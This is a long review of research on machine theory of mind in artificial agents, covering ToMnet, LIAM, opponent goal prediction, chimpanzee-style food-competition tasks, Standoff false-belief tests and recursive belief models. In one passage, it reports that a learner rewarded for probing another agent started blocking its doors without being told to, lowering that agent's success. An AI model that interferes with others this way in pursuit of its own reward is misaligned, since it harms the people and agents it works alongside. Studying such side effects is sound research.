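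Baker and colleagues then trained the agents further on five new tasks to test what else they had learned. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and scored slightly higher than the comparison agents on three of them: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. In the fifth task, a frozen agent watched boxes disappear behind a wall, and a classifier predicted from the agent's hidden state how many had gone to each side. The predictions were slightly less accurate for hide-and-seek agents than for agents trained to explore.

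The box-counting classifier is effectively a probe for information about boxes, and none of the five tasks requires the agent to know anything about another agent. No published study seems to have probed the hide-and-seek networks for representations of their opponents' intentions.

Such a study would need opponents whose intentions differ. Researchers could train hiders against a mixture of seekers from different stages, some that use ramps and some that only chase. A hider would then benefit from working out which kind it faces. To show that the hider represents more than the seeker's type, a probe of its activations would have to predict what a particular seeker is about to do, such as which of two ramps it is heading for, more accurately than a probe given only positions and velocities. The networks suit this test because they compute a separate set of activations for each of the other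 agents before combining them.

In two related projects, what an agent learns about its opponent depends heavily on the opponent and the training task. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) trains a hider from first-person images to get it to learn features for obstacles and other agents. But its seeker follows one fixed script, so there is little to learn about the seeker beyond where it is and what it will do next. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) explicitly trains part of its hiding agent to predict the seeker's action probabilities at each step, so this ability did not arise from hiding alone.

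### Giving agents a module for modelling others

Designers can supply a model of other agents instead of hoping that one develops. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called LIAM. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions into a list of numbers, z, which the policy network receives as an additional input. A decoder learns to reconstruct from z what the other agent observes and does. At each step, training reduces

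(reconstructed observation − real observation)² − log P(real action | z).

The second term is smaller when the decoder assigns a higher probability to the action the other agent took. Training requires access to the other agent's observations and actions, but during play the agent needs only its own.

The researchers tested LIAM in three games: a cooperative game about communication, a foraging game and a chase in which it controlled the prey. In each, the other agents followed one of ten fixed policies. The researchers compared LIAM with a recurrent agent that had no module and another whose module could see everything the others saw and did. In all three games, LIAM scored closer to the fully informed agent than to the agent without a module. Reward and memory alone therefore did not lead the agent without a module to make full use of the available information about the others. But the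 researchers tested LIAM with the same ten policies they used in training, so the scores don't measure how well it would do with unfamiliar partners.

In the cooperative game, each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent is red. At first, its decoder gives all three colours similar values. At step 7, it gives blue the highest value, and the agent heads for the blue landmark. After trying several more messages and seeing how its partner reacts, the agent goes to the red one instead. On average, the decoder identified the colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

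The decoder thus represents something that its partner can see and the agent can't. This is closer to representing another agent's point of view than predicting its next move would be. Still, the partner sees the colour correctly, so the agent can use the same representation for "my colour is red" and "my partner sees that I am red". Separating the two would require a game in which the partner could be wrong about the colour.

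Labelling goals makes the training target even more explicit. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion, from a list that the designers define in advance. Self Other-Modeling, which infers which coins a partner wants, also attributes goals from a predefined set.

### When predicting a rival's goal helps

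In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested when it is worth adding a module that predicts an opponent's goal. Two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls, and fog hides everything beyond two or five squares. A transformer takes the agent's observations and predicts where the opponent is heading, as a probability map over the grid. The policy receives this map as an extra input.

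The researchers labelled the training data in hindsight. If the opponent reached some food at step 20, they labelled the steps leading up to it with that food's location. They trained the predictor on games between scripted players before the agent began to learn. In earlier attempts without this pretraining, the agent learned to ignore the predictor's map while it was still mostly noise, and never began to use it.

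The table gives results for a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food. The advantage is how many more pieces the agent collected than a similar agent without the module. For the last column, the researchers blanked the predicted map during play.

| Opponent | Vision | Advantage | Advantage with the map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager used in training | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Forager used in training | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 |
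| New forager | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| New forager | 5 squares | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The agent clearly relies on the map, and against the familiar forager it does so most in thick fog. The new forager was new only to the playing agent, because the predictor's early training had included players of this kind. Each setting had three training runs, so some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

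The tracker heads for the food nearest the agent and tries to get there first. Its goal depends mostly on the agent's position, information the agent already has, so predicting the goal adds little. When the plain agent trained successfully, the module also helped little on a second map, where plenty of food was close together and losing a race for one piece mattered less.

The results in the table come from a training method that combines rewards over three steps. With a one-step method, the agent without the module often failed to learn properly, while the agent with the module never failed. In one of these settings, the module's advantage was 1.50 pieces, and it was still 0.84 with the map blanked. A module for predicting goals can therefore raise an agent's score partly by making training more stable, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the agent uses its predictions. Petran and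 Edelkamp haven't established whether this stability comes from predicting goals or from the record of past observations, which the module receives and the plain agent doesn't.

Blanking the map also gives the policy an input that was absent from its training, which could hurt its play for reasons unrelated to the lost information. A better test would move the predicted destination from one piece of food to another. If the agent uses the map as a prediction of its opponent's goal, it should switch from the food the opponent now seems likely to reach first to the piece that has become free.

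## What does a network trained to watch other agents learn about them?

An agent that plays a game learns about other players only as far as this raises its score. Researchers can also train a network only to predict what other agents will do. The best-known example is the Theory of Mind network (ToMnet), which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018).

ToMnet never acts in the world it watches and earns no reward. It sees the whole grid, including the parts that the watched agent can't see. It is trained by supervised learning, which compares each of its predictions with what the agent then did. Since it has no policy of its own, it can't predict others by assuming that they act as it would. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) instead proposes an observer that first models others as copies of itself, then learns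 about classes of agents, and eventually about individuals it meets often.

### How ToMnet works

The network has three parts:

1. The character net reads past episodes of one agent, each a sequence of grid states and actions. It turns every episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together.
2. The mental state net reads the current episode up to the present step and produces a second summary.
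3. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current state of the grid.

The output includes probabilities for the agent's next action and for which objects it will take by the end of the episode. It also includes a forecast of how the agent will divide its time among the squares, with later steps counting for less. Training reduces

−log P(real action) − Σ log P(real outcome for object k) − Σ d(s) × log d̂(s),

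where d(s) is the share of time the agent went on to spend on square s, and d̂(s) is the predicted share. Nothing in this formula refers to character, goals or beliefs. The names of the first two parts describe what the designers hoped they would learn.

### From random agents to learned ones

The first agents had no goals at all. Each chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, so Rabinowitz and colleagues could compare ToMnet with exact Bayesian inference. If an agent has taken some action k times in n observations, the chance that it takes that action next is

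(k + α) / (n + 5α),

where a small α means that most agents in the population stick to one action. After a single step to the left, the chance of another is 0.96 if α is 0.01, but only 0.25 if α is 3. ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact values for the population it had trained on. This requires only keeping count of five actions.

The next agents each strongly preferred one of four objects, received a small penalty per move and planned the best route. ToMnet received one step from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with each added step. When the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar pairs of numbers, even if ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next action.

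In a further test, a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for each move that they usually took the nearest object. Given one long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. Given a short trip to a green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would again take something close. These predictions are sensible, because a short trip is weak evidence of a preference, and they come close to goal attribution, because they carry over to new layouts.

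Finally, ToMnet observed three species of neural network agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had memory, some saw a 5 × 5 window but had no memory, and some had both the window and memory. Without any labels, ToMnet predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall, that agents without memory would take objects as they came across them, and that agents with both sight and memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

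### Objects that move out of sight

In the false-belief experiment, agents had to reach a star before taking their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly trade places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window saw only two squares in each direction, so if the swap happened entirely outside that window, its next action was the same as if nothing had moved.

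ToMnet trained on 40 agents with the window and memory, and the researchers tested it on 40 others. They built a version of the Sally-Anne test, the classic false-belief test for children. The agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star, and the objects then either traded places or didn't. The researchers measured the relative fall in the probability of turning back:

(P(back | no swap) − P(back | swap)) / P(back | no swap).

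The agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened within two squares, but turned back as before when it happened farther away. ToMnet predicted both patterns, although its input included every swap.

The result also held in ordinary mazes, but less precisely. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect agents most, but it overestimated the effect of distant ones. It also predicted that agents that missed a swap would correct their course later. In a mixed population with viewing windows from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, it inferred how far each agent could see from its past behaviour and adjusted its predictions.

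These predictions concern actions, so Rabinowitz and colleagues then added explicit predictions of beliefs. They had trained the watched agents to output, for each object, the probability that it was in each of the 121 squares and the probability that it was absent. A new ToMnet learned to predict these outputs from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with smaller windows would more often be wrong about where objects were after a swap.

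### Beliefs, distance and labels

ToMnet was trained on episodes in which agents made these mistakes, so it could have learned that agents ignore distant swaps without representing what any agent believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on episodes without any swaps, and its predictions followed qualitatively the same curves. This is good evidence against that particular explanation.

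That control might not rule out a different behavioural regularity. Even when nothing moves, an agent with a 5 × 5 window responds only to what is within two squares or what it passed earlier, so a network that predicts such agents well should learn to give distant objects little weight. The test can't separate "out of sight" from "far away" for any one kind of agent in this experiment, because both depend only on distance. The mixed population helps, because a swap three squares away is visible to an agent with a 9 × 9 window and invisible to one with a 3 × 3 window. But ToMnet could handle this by learning a different radius for each agent. Comparing an opaque wall with a glass wall at the same distance would be a better test.

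ToMnet must also have some record of where the agent came across its favourite object, because distance alone doesn't explain why the network predicts that the agent will turn back towards the old place. A network that keeps such a record, and updates it only when the agent is close enough to see a change, is tracking something very similar to a registration.

The belief report is weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied the right answers during training. The watched agents' belief readouts and actions were also separate outputs of the same hidden state, and the readouts did not drive the actions. A more informative test would have frozen the original ToMnet, trained a probe on its mental-state summary, and compared that probe with one trained on the raw input.

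However, a network can sometimes learn more than its training labels cover. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a network trained to nearly 100% accuracy on first-order questions (what one agent believes). On second-order questions (what one agent believes another believes), its average accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% across six settings. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give 33%. The network had clearly generalized beyond its training questions, but far from completely.

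### Tests outside the training data

In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts can explain many findings of this kind because the tasks are too narrow. The agents, mazes and tests used to evaluate ToMnet came from nearly the same source as its training data, and in every experiment except the one with random agents, it trained on two million batches of 16 examples. Later benchmarks based on infant studies used different situations for training and testing.

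In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) show a network eight episodes in which an agent goes to the same one of two objects, always in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places. Infants in similar experiments expect the agent to follow the object. Three networks that summarise past episodes as ToMnet does were tested on how often they rated a move to the other object as more surprising, where chance is 50%. Two scored about 48%, mostly because they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned a preferred location instead of a preferred object. The networks' training had included agents that chose the same object in varying places, but those agents did not need to travel far.

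*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used animated 3D scenes to compare an extended ToMnet with a Bayesian model that has planning and physics built in. Each model's score was the share of video pairs in which it rated the surprising video as more surprising than the other.

| Training | Extended ToMnet | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial left out | 65% | 94% |
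| One whole scenario left out | 71% | 94% |

Individual people scored 91%. The extended ToMnet matched them only on familiar kinds of trial, and there it partly relied on cues such as the agent always moving away from the harder obstacle. When training left out the trials in which an agent walks through a wall, the network scored 5% on them, meaning it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than going around it. The Bayesian model's advantage comes largely from what its designers built into it, but the comparison shows that the network had learned little of this from watching agents.

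Neither benchmark tests false beliefs. *POPKI* comes closer by varying what the agent can see. Even after researchers adapted the extended ToMnet to account for visibility, its surprise ratings did not correlate significantly with people's (correlation = 0.38, p = 0.07).

### The five tests

The tests for a model of a mind give a mixed result for the original ToMnet.

1. *Causal use.* Giving the prediction net another agent's character summary raised the loss for the next action from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing equally among five actions (1.61). Getting worse is not enough to pass, but the wall-followers provide a more specific result. With the average summary of one group, ToMnet predicted clockwise exploration, and with that of the other, anticlockwise. It therefore passes for agent types. For beliefs, the researchers report only that exchanging mental-state summaries raised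 the loss to 1.20, not that the predicted destination moved as it should.
2. *New agents.* ToMnet passes for unfamiliar agents of familiar kinds. The 40 test agents in the false-belief experiment were less varied than the number suggests, because they came from ten separately trained networks, each in four versions that differed only in their favourite object.
3. *Divergence.* Its predictions follow what the agent could have seen instead of the true state of the grid, though with a blurred boundary. As long as sight depends only on distance, this is a partial pass.
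4. *Combination.* When the researchers restricted how much information the character summary could carry, some of its numbers encoded how far an agent could see and others which object it preferred. This separates goals from eyesight, but not from beliefs about where things are. The experiment that replaces a goal, a belief and then both has not been part of this work. It would also need care, because the mental state net receives the character summary as an input and could copy the preference into its own.
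5. *Transfer.* ToMnet only predicts, so Rabinowitz and colleagues left its use inside an acting agent to future work.

### Watchers that interfere

A passive observer can learn only from the behavior it happens to see. If an agent always walks through the only gap in a wall, it may want to reach the room beyond, or it may simply be repeating a path. An observer who can open a second gap can test which explanation is right.

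Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a learner to do this. One network summarises the other agent's behaviour so far as a list of numbers, m, and uses it to predict the agent's next action. The learner's reward at each step is

‖mₜ − mₜ₋₁‖²,

the squared change in that summary. It therefore earns more by provoking behaviour that changes its model of the other agent. Training used a single fixed layout or starting sequence for most tasks. To see what the learner had picked up, the researchers let its model of the other agent carry out the tasks in new situations.

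| Task | Learner rewarded for provoking changes | Learner acting at random | Passive ToMnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the other side of a wall | 71% | 13% | 11% |
| Cross a maze with doors and tools | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Join two blocks of the right colours | 43% | 23% | 12% |
| Sort a list of numbers | 82% | 80% | 0% |

These figures are not a fair test of ToMnet as Rabinowitz and colleagues used it, with a great variety of mazes. They do show that interference can make up for a lack of variety, and in the sorting task random interference did nearly as well. But the learner started blocking doors, though it was not told to get in the other agent's way, and that agent finished its task less often. The method also assumes that the other agent always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully, which would not hold in poker.

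To test transfer, the researchers in the same study froze the network that produces m and trained two new policies that used its output, one to help an agent join two blocks and one to hinder it. Only the agent knew which colours it needed. Both policies did better than policies that used a passive watcher's summary or no summary. Evidently m contained useful information about the agent's goal, although this could be as simple as which block the agent had picked up first.

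### Choosing a policy to suit the partner

The method in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (February 2026) uses predicted intentions to decide how to cooperate in Overcooked. It starts from a pool of training partners and groups those that work well with each other's teammates. For two pairs of agents, A and B, the similarity is

(score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂).

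If each original pair scores 100 and the mixed pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 0.7. The method then trains a specialist policy and an intention network for each group, plus a general intention network for all partners. With a new partner, the agent finds the group network whose predictions are closest to the general network's and plays that group's specialist policy.

In six of seven kitchens, this agent matched or beat a single policy trained with every partner when the whole kitchen was visible. It did so in all seven when the view was restricted. Its advantage in the hardest kitchen grew with the number of training partners.

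Each of the 44 "intentions" is a specific way to pick up, place or deliver an item, so predicting them is close to predicting the partner's next useful action. Predicting the game's six basic actions instead gave similar average scores, though the detailed intentions did somewhat better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising which type of partner the agent has met, and simply predicting the partner's behaviour is nearly enough for that.

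## Can agents that learned only by playing pass a false-belief test?

ToMnet predicted that agents would fail to notice swaps outside their view, but it was only an observer and took no actions itself. To test agents that do act, researchers have recreated experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food.

### Competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, so a subordinate gained by knowing which piece the dominant couldn't see. Subordinates often got that piece, even when they had to choose before the experimenters released the dominant. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello also found that subordinates preferred food the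 dominant couldn't see, though this depended on the space in which the animals competed.

*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes the later experiments with moved food, in which subordinates also kept track of who had seen what. They got more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that hadn't. But when two pieces were hidden and the dominant had seen only one being hidden, subordinates showed no preference for the other.

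If the food is moved while the dominant can't see, a subordinate can pass the test without representing a false belief. It only needs to know that the dominant doesn't know where the food is, because a dominant that thinks the food is on the left and one that has no idea where it is are both unlikely to go straight to the food on the right. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, tested the two abilities separately in a game in which competitors took turns choosing containers. Chimpanzees took account of which food their competitor had seen hidden, but failed when the experimenter misled the competitor about where the food was. Six-year-old children passed both tests.

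Aru and Vicente proposed the food competition for artificial agents because its goal, getting food, is easy to turn into a reward. They did not expect such rewards alone to produce human-like mind reading. Human infants also have inborn biases towards faces, eyes and speech, which direct their learning to other people.

### An artificial subordinate

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a subordinate agent. It starts at the left edge of a grid, while a dominant agent and one piece of food appear at random within a 5 × 5 area. The dominant stands still, faces one of four directions and sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1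 points with each step. The episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that never eats loses 10 points.

The subordinate also sees only what is in front of it, but a recurrent layer lets it remember what it saw earlier. Its input gives the positions of whatever it can see and the direction the dominant is facing. The researchers compared two forms of this input. In the self-centred form, positions are relative to the subordinate and change as it turns. In the map-like form, positions are given as if seen by a fixed camera overhead. The subordinate's moves were also either relative (forward, left) or by compass direction (north, west).

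Agents performed well only with a self-centred view and relative moves, taking the food in 93.4% of the cases where it was safe and avoiding it in 99.3% of the cases where the dominant could see it. With a map-like view and compass moves, the figures were 78.5% and 95.9%, and results were similar with a map-like view and relative moves. The paper also reports that agents with a map-like view and compass moves took only 32.6% of the safe food, which contradicts the 78.5%. The lower figure probably belongs to the remaining combination, a self-centred view with compass moves. Wherever figures are available for both kinds of error, the agents left safe food alone more often than they took food they should have avoided.

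The map-like view was better when the network only had to predict whether the dominant could see the food. With this view, the network was right over 90% of the time after four passes through the training data, while with the self-centred view it had reached only about 83% after 20. A map seems to make it easier to work out what the dominant sees, but a self-centred view makes it easier to reach the food, because the agent can move forward when the food is straight ahead. An agent with compass moves can't apply this rule directly, because its self-centred input doesn't include which way it is facing.

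Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer and on the raw input. In three of the four kinds of agent, the probes could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food, and their accuracy rose through the network before falling slightly near the output. But in this task, the dominant sees the food exactly when the subordinate should stay away, so the probes may have picked up the subordinate's own decision instead. Adding episodes in which the dominant watches from a locked cage would separate what the dominant sees from what the subordinate should do, because the subordinate could then safely eat food that the dominant sees.

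The task tests whether an agent can respond to what another agent currently sees. There are no obstacles, so the agent can work this out with a few simple comparisons. For example, a dominant agent facing north can't see food south of it. The dominant agent's information never becomes outdated, so it can't have a false belief about the food.

Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed extensive training on the same task they were tested on. With a self-centred view, there are 26,400 possible starting arrangements. Training lasted 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, so the agent started from each arrangement more than seven times on average.

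### When the rival's information is outdated

*Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, introduced Standoff, a grid world based on a stricter version of the chimpanzee task. In its current form, an agent and an opponent face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small one go into boxes one at a time, and may then move or swap places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. When both are released, the opponent can reach any box before the agent does. It goes to where it last saw the large treat or, if it never saw the large treat, to where it last saw the small one.

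In Standoff, the agent's best choice can depend on whether the opponent has a false belief or is only ignorant. Suppose the opponent sees the small treat go into box 2 but doesn't see the large one go into box 4. If nothing else happens, the opponent takes the small treat and the agent should take the large one. But if the treats trade places while the wall is up, the opponent goes to box 2 for the small treat and finds the large one, so the agent should choose box 4 and take the small treat. An agent that considers only whether the opponent knows about the large treat would go for the large treat and lose.

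Published false-belief tests of agents trained only on reward seem to be rare. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tested a recurrent network on 47,040 trials, but trained it on the correct box for each trial instead of letting it play for rewards, so the network did not strictly learn by playing.

The researchers sorted the trials by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. Networks were right at least 97% of the time on the kinds of trial they had trained on. In the most informative experiment, networks trained on all the trials without an opponent, but on trials with an opponent only if the opponent knew where both treats were. They did poorly when the opponent was ignorant or mistaken.

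More generally, networks did almost perfectly on new kinds of trial when the better choice was usually the same size of treat as in training, and poorly otherwise. This suggests they had learned rules such as "if there is an opponent, take the small treat". The hardest new trials were those where the opponent had never seen the large treat and was wrong about the small one, as in the example with boxes 2 and 4. In 34.5% of these, the opponent's mistake led it to the large treat.

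In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the part of the problem that fails to generalise. They wrote a program that solves every trial with separate modules for what the opponent sees, what it believes and what it will choose. They then replaced one module at a time with a small neural network and trained it on the program's final choice. The training trials had no opponent, a fully informed opponent or an opponent with simple kinds of ignorance, while false beliefs appeared only in the test.

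The learned module for the opponent's belief generalised to these new trials, but the one for whether the wall blocks the opponent's view did not. With the second module, the program chose the right box only 40–52% of the time in the hardest test, compared with 20% for random guessing.

This is the best evidence here that a network can handle false beliefs that were absent from its training. However, the designers gave it a separate place to represent the opponent's belief and a correct record of when the opponent could see. The module only had to work out where the opponent last saw each treat, which is a registration.

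The researchers also tried using the same weights for the agent's own perception and beliefs as for the opponent's, much as Self Other-Modeling uses an agent's own policy to interpret another player. This did not consistently help. The agent sees every event, so its own beliefs provide no examples of ignorance or error. Randomly hiding events from the agent during training improved one shared module but did not consistently improve the others.

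Probes could show whether an ordinary network forms a representation of its opponent's belief without a component designed for it. The 2024 Standoff study suggests such probes as future work. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) comes closest to this, using feature extraction to analyse how different architectures process task-relevant information.

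### Agents built to model beliefs about beliefs

Other researchers have added a model of beliefs to agents that do learn by playing for rewards. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) define a zeroth-order belief as a belief about the state of the game, and a first-order belief as a belief about another player's zeroth-order belief.

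During training, the agent can access the other player's observations after a game. It runs its own belief network on them to find out what it would have believed in that player's place, then learns to predict this belief from its own observations alone. This lets it represent a player who lacks information, but not one who reasons differently than it does.

A small game illustrates what the model has to represent. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Player 1 can open a door or listen, and each time they listen they have a 50% chance of hearing a growl and learning where the tiger is. Player 2 can tell whether there was a growl, but not which door it came from, and has to predict whether player 1 will open a door.

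After a growl, player 1 is certain about the tiger, but player 2 doesn't know which door player 1 is certain about. A model that represents player 1's belief by a single guess gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, whether or not there was a growl. If the model draws ten guesses from the same belief, they all agree after a growl. After silence, the probability that all ten are "left" is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. In the experiments, agents that learned from ten guesses solved the game and agents that learned from one failed. The same was true in a three-player version that requires second-order beliefs.

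The game shows that the method can represent how certain another player is, but it would be a poor test for an ordinary agent, because an agent could solve it with the rule "player 1 opens a door after a growl", and because player 1 is sometimes uncertain but never holds a false belief.

Moreno and colleagues also used a larger game based on rock-paper-scissors, in which two players walk around collecting the three items and can't see what the other has collected. Agents with either level of belief model scored higher than both agents without one and agents trained to predict their opponent's observations and actions. When three agents with first-order models trained alongside three with zeroth-order models, the first-order agents earned more on average over eight runs. This advantage disappeared when the first-order agents learned from single guesses, so it probably didn't come just from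 having an extra prediction task. They did not separately test situations where the opponent was mistaken.

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) studied what they call symmetric machine theory of mind, in a world where every agent can move, see, speak and listen. According to Michelson and colleagues, agents whose policies used estimates of others' beliefs did better than agents without such estimates, but much worse than agents that received the others' true beliefs. Evidently, these agents could use information about beliefs but were much worse at inferring it.

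### Training and test conditions that would isolate belief tracking

An agent that trains on a false-belief task can learn the right action for each arrangement separately. The Standoff networks that trained on every trial with an opponent saw each trial about 54 times on average, so their high accuracy is weak evidence of how they chose. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly reports that rewarding small language models for correct answers raised their scores on the trained tests but not on variations. Only success in conditions absent from training is good evidence of belief tracking.

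A simplified version of Standoff shows which conditions to leave out. The large treat starts in box A and the small one in box B. Instead of tracking the opponent's belief, an agent could take the large treat unless the opponent saw the treat reach its current box, a rule like the one Povinelli and Vonk proposed for chimpanzees.

| Condition | Used in | Opponent goes to | Best choice | Rule's choice |
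|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Training | – | Large | Large |
| Opponent sees both treats placed | Training | A | Small | Small |
| Opponent sees both placed and sees them trade places | Training | B | Small | Small |
| Opponent sees only the small treat placed | Training | B | Large | Large |
| Opponent sees both placed but misses the trade | Test only | A | Large | Large |
| Opponent sees only the small treat placed and misses the trade | Test only | B | Small | Large |
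| Cart follows a list that shows only the small treat, printed before the trade | Test only | B | Small | Large |

In the usual false-belief test, the opponent sees both treats placed but doesn't see them trade places. The rule passes this test. It fails only when the opponent has never seen the large treat and also doesn't see the treats trade places. As in the goggles test, the agent should receive no rewards in the test conditions. Training should include some trials without an opponent in which the treats trade places, and some trials in which the wall goes up while nothing important happens. Otherwise, the agent might fail just because the events are unfamiliar.

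The cart is the non-social control, as in the earlier grid world. In training, it collects the best treat on its list, which may be incomplete but is never outdated. If the agent passes with the opponent but not with the cart, it may be using something specific to other agents. If it passes with both, it may be tracking outdated records in general. Sahin and colleagues found that such tracking explained part of a language model's success.

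Michelson and colleagues point out that an agent could take another shortcut by labeling each event as seen or unseen, as though all opponents shared one mind. Researchers could rule this out by having two opponents watch different events and then releasing only one of them, much as Hare and colleagues replaced the dominant chimpanzee.

The same conditions would make probes more informative. An opponent that has seen only the small treat placed believes the same thing whether or not the treats later trade places, but the agent should take the large treat in one case and the small treat in the other. A probe that correctly decodes the opponent's belief in both cases can't just be decoding which treat the agent wants, as the probes in the subordinate's network might have been. Using all five boxes would also make it harder for the probe to infer the opponent's belief from where the agent itself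 is going.
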